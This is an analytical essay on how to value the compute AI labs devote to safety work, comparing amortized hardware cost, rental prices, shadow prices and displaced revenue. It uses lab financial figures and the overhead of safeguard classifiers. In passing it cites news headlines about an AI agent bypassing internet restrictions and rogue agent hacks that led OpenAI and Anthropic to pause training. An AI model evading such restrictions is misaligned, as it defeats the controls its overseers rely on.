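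A lab could make its safety budget look smaller without changing any experiments. If it extended the assumed life of its hardware from four years to six, as *The Useful Life Question* describes Microsoft and Alphabet doing for their servers, its safety team's hardware would appear to cost a third less per year.

### The case for amortized cost

Rajgopal, who compares several ways of valuing a chip, describes historical cost as objective, audited and easy to check against the cash a company spent. These advantages matter for safety budgets because labs have a reason to exaggerate them. A company can still choose a flattering useful life, and different lives for different servers, but outsiders can sometimes see the effect. Meta's annual report, for example, stated how much its longer server life cut depreciation. Outsiders have no similar way to check an estimate of lost revenue.

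Amortized cost is also steadier than rental prices. If a lab runs the same safety experiments on the same chips for two years, straight-line amortization gives the same spending for each year. Chip and salary costs can also be added together on a similar basis, since both reflect what the company paid.

Amortized cost matches a lab's accounts well only if the lab owns its hardware. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Most of the chips it uses are on other companies' books, so an outsider couldn't calculate their amortized cost without knowing what those companies paid for them.

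### The sunk-cost objection

The purchase price of a chip is a sunk cost, meaning the lab cannot get it back whatever it does next. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to use its H100s for a safety experiment or for serving customers. It has already spent $40,000 per chip either way, so the purchase price doesn't affect the choice. If it runs the experiment, it gives up the revenue from serving customers, which has no fixed relation to the amortized cost of $1.14 an hour.

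So few chips fail that they lose value mainly because newer ones appear, which happens at the same rate whether they are running an experiment or idle. The lab would therefore have lost most of the "value lost during the run" in the Cottier formula even without the experiment.

Historical cost can also rank labs wrongly. If one lab paid $25,000 per chip and another paid $40,000 for the same chip during a shortage, their hardware costs over a four-year life would be $0.71 and $1.14 per chip-hour. The second lab would appear to spend 60 percent more on identical safety work.

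The events of 2026 are a good test of this objection. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year rental price of an H100 rose 38 percent. If a lab had bought an H100 for $40,000 in October 2023 and depreciated it over four years, the chip's book value would have fallen 21 percent in those five months, from $20,000 to about $15,800. The straight-line charge would have stayed at $1.14 an hour, and the Cottier charge would have fallen 13 percent. Neither charge reflects that the chip's time had become more valuable to other users. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that even an H100 in Meta's fleet was worth more than a year earlier because compute was still scarce.

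The mismatch gets worse at the end of the chip's accounting life. In October 2027 its book value reaches zero, and the accounting cost of a month of work on 1,000 such chips drops from $0.88 million to about $44,000, all of it for electricity. Zuckerberg expects Meta to keep using its GPUs after they are fully depreciated. If a lab gave its safety researchers the oldest chips, their compute could look almost free while customers were still willing to pay for it.

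### Recovering the cost over a full cycle

Defenders of amortized cost can reply that hardware is a sunk cost only after the lab buys it, and a lab planning its next fleet can still buy fewer chips. If it expects safety work to take 5 percent of its hours, it has to buy about 5 percent more capacity than its other work needs, and the price of those extra chips is a cost of safety research. Over a full investment cycle, the lab also has to earn back what it spends on hardware or stop buying it. Rental prices may rise above cost in a shortage and fall below it in a glut, but competition should keep them from staying far from cost forever.

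This reply is right about planning, but it supports a higher price than $1.20, because a buyer also has to recover interest and building costs. Some of Anthropic's chip financing gives an idea of the interest. Anthropic can cover rent on chips from Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes that carry 9 percent compounding interest, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the rate rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The notes can convert into shares, so 9 percent is only a rough guide to the cost of borrowing.

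At 9 percent interest, paying off a $40,000 chip in four equal yearly instalments costs about $12,350 a year, which raises the hardware cost from $1.14 to $1.41 an hour. Adding Zeoli's $0.40 for power and data centre space gives $1.81. If the chip is busy only 70 percent of the time, each hour of use costs about $2.41, slightly more than the $2.35 rental price. With a six-year life, the $1.81 falls to $1.42 and the $2.41 to $1.85. Much of the apparent gap between owning and renting therefore comes from costs that the $1.20 figure excludes.

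Rents and costs also may not balance for any particular purchase. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 will bring in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, assuming it rents for $2.35 an hour in the last three. Discounted at 9 percent a year, that is worth roughly $80,000 at the time of purchase, twice what the chip cost. A buyer who expected the same return from the next generation of chips would give up far more than the purchase price by reserving some for safety. A buyer who bought just before a glut might give up less than the purchase price.

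Whether the sunk-cost objection applies depends largely on how far ahead a lab is planning. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it can still avoid the cost of chips for safety work planned for 2029. But its hardware bill will be the same whether or not it runs a particular experiment next week.

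## The shadow price of scarce compute

When a lab plans next week's experiments, its managers can only decide which jobs get the chips it already has. The shadow price measures what the lab loses when some of those chips go to the safety team.

### Dividing a fixed number of hours

Suppose a lab has *C* GPU-hours in a month and divides them among serving products (*p*), training models (*t*) and safety (*s*). Let *V* be the dollar value the lab puts on everything it achieves with those hours. Its problem is to

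maximize *V*(*p*, *t*, *s*) subject to *p* + *t* + *s* ≤ *C*

The marginal value of a use is how much *V* rises when that use gets one more hour. If an extra hour is worth $9 in serving and $6 in training, the lab gains $3 by moving an hour from training to serving. As it moves more hours, it runs out of the best serving jobs and has to cut better training jobs, so the two values get closer. The lab has nothing left to gain from moving hours when

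∂*V*/∂*p* = ∂*V*/∂*t* = ∂*V*/∂*s* = λ

λ is the shadow price, or Lagrange multiplier. It is the value of one more GPU-hour, because the lab would gain the same amount wherever it used the hour.

Suppose a lab has 10 million GPU-hours, or about 13,700 chips for a month. The table shows the value of each successive million hours in each use, in millions of dollars (equivalent to dollars per hour).

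| Million hours | Product | Training | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 2nd | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| 3rd | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 4th | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 5th | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6th | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7th | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After the seventh million hours, each additional hour is worth less than $2 in any use. These numbers are all invented, and at a real lab the training and safety columns would be little more than managers' guesses.

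The lab does best by picking the ten largest numbers in the table. That gives 4 million hours to product, 4 million to training and 2 million to safety, for a total value of $123 million. The best job left over is the fifth million hours of product work, so the shadow price is $5 an hour. (The last million hours in each use are worth $8, $6 and $9, which aren't equal because the blocks are so large. Smaller blocks would bring them together.)

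The average hour at this lab is worth $12.30, more than twice the shadow price. Dividing a lab's total output by its total hours therefore overstates what one more hour would add.

At a shadow price of $5 an hour, the safety program's 2 million hours of compute are worth $10 million. If the lab cancelled the program, it would use those hours for more product work worth $5 million and $4 million, or $9 million in total. The shadow price is accurate for a small project but somewhat too high for a whole program, because the lab would fill the freed hours with less and less valuable jobs.

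The model assumes that the lab can move hours one at a time and that each extra hour given to a use is worth a bit less than the last. A big training run breaks both assumptions, since it needs thousands of chips at once and may be worth little if it stops nine tenths of the way through. To price safety work that competes with such a run, the lab would have to compare two complete plans, one with the run and one without it.

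### Idle chips and rented chips

If the lab has more chip-hours than its useful jobs need, some chips sit idle and the shadow price is zero, because one more hour would only add to the idle time. The safety team could then use the idle chips for the price of the electricity, about $0.06 an hour in the earlier H100 example.

If the lab can rent more chips, the rent is an upper limit on the shadow price, as it was on the opportunity cost. At $2.35 an hour, the lab in the table would rent another 4 million hours, 3 million for product work and 1 million for training, and then stop, because every remaining job is worth $2 an hour or less. With smaller blocks, the shadow price would equal the rent.

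*Incentive Engineering*, a work on computing systems that run as markets, makes a similar argument about the long run. Owners can profit by adding processors when processor time costs much more inside such a system than outside, and by selling some when it costs much less. The internal price may swing from moment to moment, but its average should therefore stay near the outside price. The argument holds only if owners can buy and sell processors freely, which the shortage of 2026 often prevented.

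### Where the idea comes from

Shadow prices are a standard part of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under several limits at once. Leonid Kantorovich and George Dantzig developed the method separately in the 1930s and 1940s. If a factory has limited machine time, timber and labour, the calculation that finds its best plan also gives a shadow price for each, which is zero for anything the plan doesn't use up.

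Several resources limit an AI lab too, including power, secure clusters and researchers. If a safety team has spare chips but too few people to design experiments, the shadow price is high for its people and may be zero for its chips.

In *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing*, Hirshleifer (1956) studied what one division of a company should charge another for its goods. According to Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing*, he concluded that it should charge the market price or, if there is none, the producing division's marginal cost. By that rule, average cost is the right charge only if it equals one of these.

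The marginal cost of an hour on a chip is the electricity, plus the cost of delaying another job if the chip is busy. Charging the safety team an amortized $1.20 for every hour would therefore be too much in a slow month and probably too little in a busy one. But Hirshleifer's rule requires knowledge that head office may not have, as Stanford GSB notes. An executive ranking 300 research projects is unlikely to know what another thousand GPU-hours would add to each.

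In the 1960s, universities and companies had the same problem with their mainframes. Most university computing centres charged average cost, and Smidt's *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services* (1968) argues that this leads to high charges when the machine has spare capacity, and low charges with long queues when it doesn't. For example, if a cluster costs $1.20 per available GPU-hour and teams use half of the hours, the average cost per hour used is $2.40. If they use all of the hours, the charge falls to $1.20, even though the chips are now scarce.

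Norman Nielsen also opposed average-cost charges. According to Cotton's *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (1973), Nielsen and Smidt both wanted prices to move with demand, so that users would ask for about as much time as the machine had. Nielsen looked for ways to protect users from frequent price changes. He also argued that an organisation always allocates its computer time somehow, even if it never decides how.

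Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist, set up a futures market in which users bid for time on a PDP-1, an early computer. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) reports that each user got a budget based on their project's importance, and that users learned to bid sensibly over time. The bids alone set the price, so it depended on users' budgets and not on the machine's average cost. If an AI lab ran the same auction and doubled its safety team's budget, the team could bid more, and the price of chips would probably rise for everyone.

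Other economists in the debate, Singer, Kanter and Moore, wrote that "prices are a rationing device, not a mechanism for recovering cost." Cotton credits Paul Oliver with the reply that someone has to pay for the computer. Cotton thought a computing centre could let prices follow demand and still recover its costs over a longer period. For a lab that wants to value its safety work, average cost can therefore be a good guide over several years but a bad one in any particular month.

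Google later tried a much larger internal market, though it was for ordinary processors, memory and disk space, and came well before the current shortage of AI chips. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2025) describe six experimental auctions in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*. Engineering teams received budgets and bid the most they would pay for a bundle of resources. The software then raised the price of anything in short supply until demand no longer exceeded supply.

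A resource's starting price in each cluster was its cost multiplied by a factor that depended on how full the cluster was. The factor was above 1 in overused clusters and at most 1 in underused ones. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, a resource that cost $1.20 would start at $1.80 in an overused cluster and $0.60 in an underused one.

Before the auctions, Google had charged a fixed price. Under the new prices, several large teams sold their space in crowded clusters and moved to cheaper ones. Others paid a large premium to stay because moving their software would have been expensive. So the same hardware was worth quite different amounts in different places, and the fixed price had not reflected this. An AI lab probably has the same problem, since an H100 next to the data a job needs is worth more to that job than one in another country.

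Markets like these are rare. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues say in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that the 1960s research was short-lived because pricing was complicated and most shared computers had a single owner and cooperative users. People also struggle to say how much they would pay for four hours of computing when a deadline is a week away. A safety team would find this at least as hard, because it has no sales to compare with the cost.

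### Testing the argument

The argument for using the shadow price has two premises. The first is that the cost of doing something is the value of the best alternative you give up. The second is that a lab can't get more chips in the short run, so safety work displaces other work. If both are true, an hour of compute spent on safety costs the lab what that hour would have been worth on the best job still waiting.

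Valuing compute by its best alternative use is standard economics, and the sunk-cost problem with amortized prices is a good reason to accept it. But the best alternative may not be what the lab actually gives up. Suppose managers make room for a safety project by cutting product work worth $8 an hour, when they could have cut training work worth $6. The lab loses $8, $2 of which is due to the managers' poor choice. Labs ration chips through executives' decisions and personal persuasion as well as careful ranking, so mistakes like this must be common. The cost of an hour of safety compute then depends on which team gave it up, and there may be no single shadow price.

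Whether the supply of chips is fixed depends on how long the safety work lasts. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*, OpenAI said that it must commit to compute years in advance and that its capacity is sometimes ahead of usage and sometimes behind, but it also described contracts that leave it some flexibility. Labs have also found large amounts of compute at short notice, as Google and Anthropic did with SpaceX.

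If a lab can rent more chips within weeks, the shadow price applies only until they arrive. Suppose the team using 1,000 H100s for a month is at a lab where the best waiting job is worth $5 per GPU-hour. If the lab can't get more chips, the team's 730,000 GPU-hours cost $3.65 million. If the lab can rent replacements after one week at $2.35 per GPU-hour, the first 168,000 hours cost $0.84 million and the other 562,000 cost $1.32 million, totaling $2.16 million. That is much closer to the $1.72 million the whole month would cost at the rental price.

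Safety work also doesn't always displace other work. Cotton describes computer centres whose machines are full by day and spare at night, and AI products have busy and quiet hours too. If half of the team's GPU-hours run on chips that nobody else wants, and the other half displace work worth $5 per GPU-hour, the month costs about $1.8 million plus some electricity. A safety job that frequently saves its progress can run on spare chips and release them when customers return. Restarting uses extra GPU-hours, but each hour costs the lab less.

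Spare hours are probably scarce at a busy lab, though. Training and research can also run at night, and within a week OpenAI's researchers had taken over most of the chips freed from Astra, the company's restricted new model. An hour is free only if no other team could use it.

Most safety experiments can wait for spare chips, but safeguard classifiers use the most chips at the busiest times, when the shadow price is highest. Two safety programs that use the same number of GPU-hours can therefore cost a lab very different amounts.

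A third complication is that some safety work improves the product. Suppose an hour spent training a model to be honest about its mistakes displaces work worth $5 but makes the model $2 more valuable to customers. The lab's net sacrifice is $3. If the same hour made the model $6 more valuable, a lab with no interest in safety would do the work anyway, and calling the $5 a sacrifice would be odd.

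For safety work with a commercial benefit of *g* dollars an hour, λ − *g* is a better measure of what the lab gives up for safety. If the lab is only just willing to do the work, λ − *g* is also what it must think the safety benefit is worth. But outsiders can't see *g*, and the lab has a reason to understate it. A lab that wants credit for its safety budget will say it did the work for safety, and can tell investors that the same work improves its products.

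### The same research at two labs

The most serious problem with the shadow price is that it depends on what the lab wants. A second lab might have the same 10 million GPU-hours and the same opportunities but value every hour of product work twice as much. Its best plan would be to use 5 million hours for product, 3 million for training and 2 million for safety. The best job left over would be the sixth million hours of product work, which it values at $8 an hour.

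Both labs use 2 million hours for safety, and we can suppose they run the same experiments. The first lab's safety compute costs $10 million and the second's $16 million. The second lab appears to do 60 percent more for safety because it cares more about its products.

The shadow price would be a strange basis for ranking labs. A company's reported safety spending could rise because it launched a popular video generator that competes for chips, or fall because it lost customers, even if it ran the same evaluations. Labs would also report their own estimates of what an hour of training is worth, which outsiders can't check.

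A lab's shadow price can rise because the lab cares more about safety, so a high one isn't reliable evidence that the lab is commercially minded. If the first lab valued safety four times as much and everything else the same, it would give safety 3 million hours, and the most valuable job left without compute would be training worth $6 an hour. At that shadow price, the safety program would cost $18 million.

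The best reply is that the shadow price measures sacrifice, and two labs can sacrifice different amounts to do the same research. If a surgeon and a student each spend a Saturday painting a school, the school gets the same amount of painting done. But the surgeon may have turned down a shift worth thousands of dollars, and anyone measuring what each gave up should count that. Likewise, the second lab gives up more by its own standards, and it chose to do so.

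This reply works, but it limits the uses of the shadow price. The shadow price can help show whether a lab is willing to give up something it values, but it doesn't measure how much safety research the lab did, for which GPU-hours are better, or whether the research was any good. The dollar amount can also mislead about sacrifice, since the second lab has more to lose in total. It gives up $16 million, or 8.8 percent of the $181 million it gets from all its hours, which is close to the first lab's 8.1 percent.

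### What society gives up

A lab's loss can also be larger or smaller than society's. Customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, so if safety work takes compute away from serving them, they bear some of the loss. Training is harder to judge. Suppose an hour of training is worth $5 to a lab, but $4 of that comes from winning customers from a competitor with a nearly identical product. If the training doesn't happen, the competitor keeps that $4, so society loses only $1.

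If the training also imposes $2 of risk on other people, for example by making a dangerous model arrive before anyone knows how to control it, society is $1 better off without the training. The social cost of the safety hour is then negative, even though the lab gave up $5.

People who think AI is advancing too fast would put many training hours in this category. In their view, pricing slower capability training as a cost of safety counts a benefit to society as a loss. OpenAI's leaders have accepted a milder version of this view. The forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI expects confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace of AI progress." This implies that some delays are worth their cost, but not that they cost nothing.

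There are good reasons to doubt the stronger view as a general rule. Some of the displaced training would have led to better medical or scientific tools, and people who needed them would have to wait. A careful lab that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one, in which case the dangerous model arrives at about the same time. Safety hours might also displace serving or ordinary research instead of the training that critics worry about. The social cost probably varies a lot between displaced jobs, so neither zero nor the lab's own $5 is a safe default.

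The difference between a lab's cost and society's cost matters most to a regulator. The shadow price, if anyone could measure it, would fairly estimate the burden a safety rule puts on a company. But to decide whether the rule is worthwhile, a regulator would need to know the cost to everyone, and could reasonably adopt a rule that is expensive for every lab if its cost to society is low.

### What happens when a lab pauses training

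OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a difficult case for the shadow price. In August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold afterward. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes this as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." In September the company announced a second pause covering training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

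Suppose the lab in the table stops half of its training for safety reasons, leaving training with only 2 million hours. The other 2 million go to product work worth $5 and $4 an hour. The best job still waiting is now worth $3 an hour, which becomes the shadow price. The safety compute is then worth $6 million, down from $10 million before the pause, even though the safety team still has the same 2 million hours and runs the same experiments.

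But the pause cost the lab $7 million, because it gave up training worth $16 million for product work worth $9 million. Its reported safety compute nevertheless fell by $4 million that month. Anyone who uses the shadow price to judge a lab's commitment should therefore add the cost of the pause as a separate item. A count of GPU-hours would also leave out this cost, but it would at least show that the safety team's work hadn't changed.

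That example assumes the freed chips can do any other job. But the pause may have made some chips scarcer. OpenAI said in August that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, and that it was moving safety and alignment workloads first. Space in those environments was presumably limited at the start. A safety job there might have kept an important Astra training job waiting, so an hour there could have cost more than before the pause, while an hour on an ordinary cluster cost less.

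Moving the safety workloads first also implies that the restrictions had interrupted some of them. The September pause explicitly included evaluations. If safety hours also fell, a before-and-after price comparison would be a poor measure of how the lab's safety effort had changed.

OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement where the freed chips went. It says it slowed some advanced training runs to speed up work on safeguards, but this could mean that it reassigned staff, chips or both. Since researchers quickly found other uses for Astra's chips, the shadow price presumably stayed above zero. It probably fell, though, because OpenAI had chosen Astra over those other uses. Nothing published shows by how much, and there are no similar figures for September.

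Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic also stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. The value of an hour of compute was therefore changing at both companies at about the same time, for reasons that had little to do with how much safety research either was doing.

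## Estimating the value of the work displaced

A lab's accounts contain some of the numbers needed to estimate a shadow price for its chips. Anthropic published its figures in October 2026 to sell shares, and researchers have pieced together OpenAI's from press reports. How to use these numbers depends on what the safety team's chips would otherwise have done. The value is easier to estimate if they would have served customers, because that brings in money right away.

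### What an hour of serving earns

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Suppose compute is the only such cost, and a lab pays *c* for a GPU-hour that earns revenue *R*. Its gross margin is *m* = (*R* − *c*) / *R*, which rearranges to

*R* = *c* / (1 − *m*)

At a rent of $2.35 an hour and a margin of 80 percent, a chip earns $2.35 / 0.2 = $11.75 in revenue per hour. An outsider can calculate this without knowing how many tokens a chip produces in an hour or what customers pay for them.

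If the lab has already committed to the rent, giving the hour to the safety team costs it the full $11.75, because it pays the $2.35 rent either way. The loss is smaller if the lab could have avoided the rent. For example, if it delays a product for safety reasons and hands back the chips that would have run it, it loses $11.75 in revenue but saves $2.35 in rent, for a net loss of $9.40 an hour. This is also the right amount to add to a safety budget that already includes the rent, since adding $11.75 would count the rent twice.

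When margins are high, small errors in them matter a lot. At 90 percent instead of 80, the same hour would earn $23.50.

Actual margins have varied widely. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) gives an educated guess of about 30 percent for OpenAI's gross margin from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, and reports that Anthropic projected about 40 percent for 2025. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, which Tom's Hardware converts to a margin of 85 percent.

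That serving cost leaves out the cost of free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which Tom's Hardware puts at no more than $640 million. Including it would lower the margin to about 81 percent. A forum post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, estimates a margin of 83 to 89 percent at Anthropic's API prices, based on estimated hardware costs and guessed model sizes.

| Lab and period | Gross margin | Revenue per GPU-hour at $2.35 rent |
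|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2025 | 30% (range 25–45%) | $3.40 ($3.10–$4.30) |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | 40% | $3.90 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, with free access | 81% | $12.40 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | $15.70 |
| Anthropic's API prices, 2026 (forum estimate) | 83–89% | $13.80–$21.40 |

An 80 percent margin is therefore realistic for Anthropic in 2026 but would have been far too high for OpenAI a year earlier. The table also assumes that both labs paid $2.35 an hour, though their actual rents probably differed.

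Revenue per serving hour provides a check on the OpenAI result that doesn't use a rent or a margin. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about half of compute used for serving, implies about 635 million serving hours a month. Sevilla and colleagues put revenue at about $1.7 billion a month by then, or $2.70 per serving hour. This is slightly below the $3.40 in the table, but uncertainty about the number of chips could easily explain the difference.

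Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's serving costs. If so, an hour spent on paying customers earned roughly $4.50 to $5.40. Free users brought in no revenue at the time, though some may have subscribed later.

When a lab loses a sale, it avoids other costs besides compute. Cloud companies that resell Claude take a cut, and Anthropic keeps 66 percent of its revenue after paying these fees and its marketing costs. If it avoided all of those costs on a lost sale, the loss would fall from $15.70 to about $12.70 an hour. It would probably avoid the fees but not all of the marketing costs.

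### From the average hour to the last one

An average hour of serving earns $11.75, but a lab that has to give up 1 percent of its serving hours will try to give up the least valuable ones. It might limit free users, postpone discounted overnight jobs, or lower the usage caps on fixed-price subscriptions. Subscribers who hit a lower cap still pay the same fee that month, so the lab loses money only if some cancel.

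Even if all customers paid by the token, the last hour would usually add less revenue than the average one, because a lab that wants to sell more has to lower its price. Let *P* be the average revenue per hour and *e* the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. One more hour then adds

*P* × (1 − 1/*e*)

Suppose a lab sells 100 hours at $11.75 each and *e* is 2. To sell one more hour, it has to cut the price of every hour by about half a percent, to $11.69. Revenue rises from $1,175 to about $1,181, so the extra hour adds about $6. The formula gives $5.88, half the original $11.75 price. An elasticity of 4 would give $8.81. The value of 2 is illustrative, and the right value probably differs between products.

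At an elasticity of 1.25, the last hour adds $2.35, the same as the rent. Economists would expect this from a company that can rent as many chips as it likes and sets its prices to maximize profit. Yet its average hour earns five times as much, so a high margin may mean that customers have few good alternatives rather than that chips are scarce.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he expects an industry like this, in which a few companies with somewhat different models compete without driving margins to zero. If he is right, labs could keep high margins even after the chip shortage ends, and $11.75 would then greatly overstate what they give up for an hour of safety work.

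For now, though, Anthropic is short of chips. If such a lab keeps its prices fixed and turns customers away, it can sell an extra hour at the current price. The loss from a displaced hour is then close to the full $11.75, provided the next customer in line pays about as much as the average one. The right adjustment therefore depends on whether the lab handles the shortage by raising prices or by making customers wait.

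Some of the revenue also comes from customers who break the lab's terms of service. Anthropic estimates that such customers accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Taking an hour of compute from one of them reduces revenue just as taking it from any other customer would, but few people would call that a sacrifice.

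### What Microsoft gave up

Companies rarely say what they would have earned by dividing their chips differently. Microsoft came close on its January 2026 earnings call. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, had grown 39 percent over the year, or 38 percent after adjusting for exchange rates. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that if the company had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters, growth would have been "over 40" percent.

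This is good evidence that a large company can estimate the revenue it loses when it uses chips for something else, but the estimate is hard to convert into an hourly price. Microsoft (2026) later reported that Azure revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41 percent, which implies about $71 billion the year before, or $18 billion a quarter. One percentage point of growth is therefore worth about $180 million a quarter.

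Microsoft didn't say how many GPUs had gone elsewhere. If 100,000 had gone elsewhere for the whole quarter, a growth rate of 40 percent would imply a loss of about $0.80 per GPU-hour, and 45 percent would imply almost $5. "Over 40" is consistent with both. *Microsoft demand backlog doubles to $625 billion thanks to OpenAI* (Gerut, 2026) says growth would have been "well above" 39 percent, which is stronger than what Hood said.

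Azure's lost revenue also differs from Microsoft's net loss. Hood said new GPUs go first to the company's own Copilot products, then to research and development, and Azure gets the rest. Copilot customers pay too, so some of the revenue missing from Azure appeared elsewhere in Microsoft's accounts. GPUs used for research brought in no offsetting revenue that quarter, but Hood gave no separate figure for research.

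Azure also differs from an AI lab in that it rents out computing capacity as well as selling access to models. It earns about the market rent on an hour of rented chips, while a lab that serves its own model on the same chips may earn several times more. Azure also sells many services that barely use GPUs.

Microsoft's July call is better evidence that extra capacity sells. Azure grew 43 percent that quarter, partly because engineers got more out of existing chips and installed new ones sooner. Hood said the company "quickly monetized" this capacity and that demand still exceeded supply. If a safety project at such a company had used the extra capacity, it would very likely have displaced sales that quarter.

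### Safeguards that run during serving

Safeguard classifiers displace serving most directly, because they need chips at the same time as the product. Unless some chips are idle at that moment, the classifiers use chip-hours the lab could otherwise sell.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would add 23.7 percent to the cost of serving. Anthropic's researchers based this estimate on the number of tokens each classifier would read and write in 1,000 real exchanges with Claude.

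A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut this drastically. The new system begins with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model produced while writing its answer. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The probe sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier.

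The new system used 3.5 percent as much compute as the researchers' version of the old one. The same reduction would bring the original overhead of 23.7 percent down to about 0.8 percent, which fits the "roughly 1%" that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports. The new system also resisted attacks better, so in this case safety compute fell because of better engineering, not less effort.

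Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that classifiers made up close to 5 percent of total inference costs for some models. This is higher than Anthropic's 1 percent, but both can be right because the 1 percent is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add about 5 percent on a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Some models may also still have had older classifiers.

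Suppose a lab has 1 million GPU-hours for serving and safeguards together. At an overhead of 23.7 percent, the classifiers take 23.7 GPU-hours for every 100 used for serving, or about 19 percent of the total (23.7 / 123.7).

| Safeguard | Share of the 1 million hours | Value at $2.35 | Value at $11.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 19.2% | $450,000 | $2.25 million |
| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 1.0% | $23,000 | $116,000 |
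| Classifiers at Amodei's 5 percent | 5.0% | $118,000 | $588,000 |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, at 20 percent overhead | 16.7% | $392,000 | $1.96 million |

The last row assumes that OpenAI monitors everything it serves. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that in practice OpenAI monitors agents, including all tool-using work in the public version of Astra. Ordinary chat would need less monitoring.

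Amodei worries that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers, since nothing requires companies to keep them. During a shortage, the incentive to remove a classifier is greater than the cost of running it. Dropping a 5 percent classifier would save a lab with spare chips at most the rent, $118,000 in this example, but a lab with customers waiting could sell those hours for up to $588,000.

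Still, the $588,000 is a misleading measure of what a lab sacrifices if it wouldn't release the model without safeguards. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 and several later models needed stronger protections before release, including the classifiers. Under that policy, it would have had no revenue from those models without the classifiers, so the classifier hours are part of the cost of selling them. The full displaced revenue is a better measure for a lab that would otherwise have sold the model unprotected.

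### When the chips would have trained a model

Safety research often displaces other research rather than the serving of customers. Amodei told Patel that a lab decides how much compute to buy, but customer demand then largely determines how much goes to serving. When demand is higher than expected, "research gets squeezed." At a lab that works this way, an hour of compute for the safety team mostly comes out of training and experiments. At Microsoft, where Azure gets the compute left over from other uses, it would more likely come out of sales.

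A lab earns nothing from training a model until the model is finished, and it may earn nothing then. One simple way to estimate the return is to divide what the model eventually earned by what the lab spent developing it. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, and made about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. That is a return of $0.40 per dollar spent. If research chips earned the same return, a chip-hour that cost $2.35 was worth $0.94.

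This estimate is almost certainly too low. As Sevilla and colleagues point out, research for one model also helps with later ones, and a good model attracts customers and investors even if it loses money. OpenAI's managers presumably expected to get back more than 40 cents per dollar spent, or they would have spent less.

Another method is to ask how long the lost hours delay the next model. Let *g* be the extra profit per month that the lab would earn from having the new model, *T* the months of research leading up to it, and *H* the GPU-hours that this research uses. If progress is proportional to hours, taking one hour away delays the model by *T*/*H* months, so the hour is worth

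*v* = *g* × *T* / *H*

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At $2.35 an hour, that would buy about 2.5 billion GPU-hours. If the resulting models add $1 billion a month to profit for six months, each GPU-hour is worth $1 billion × 6 / 2.5 billion, or $2.40. If they add $3 billion a month, it's worth $7.20.

The hard part is estimating *g*. According to Anthropic's filing, quoted by OnlyCFO in *Anthropic’s S-1*, model versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80 percent of revenue in the last three of those months. Anthropic's revenue in that quarter was about $16.7 billion, judging by the nine-month total in Mint, so the new models earned at least $4.5 billion a month. Using the whole $4.5 billion as *g* gives $10.70 per GPU-hour.

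That would be the loss only if every customer of the new models had left when Anthropic delayed them. Most would presumably have kept using the older versions, at least for a while. How many would leave depends on the competition. Sevilla and colleagues say that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months, so a one-month delay could use up a large part of a lab's time in the lead. If every later model is then also a month late, the lab loses that time again with each release.

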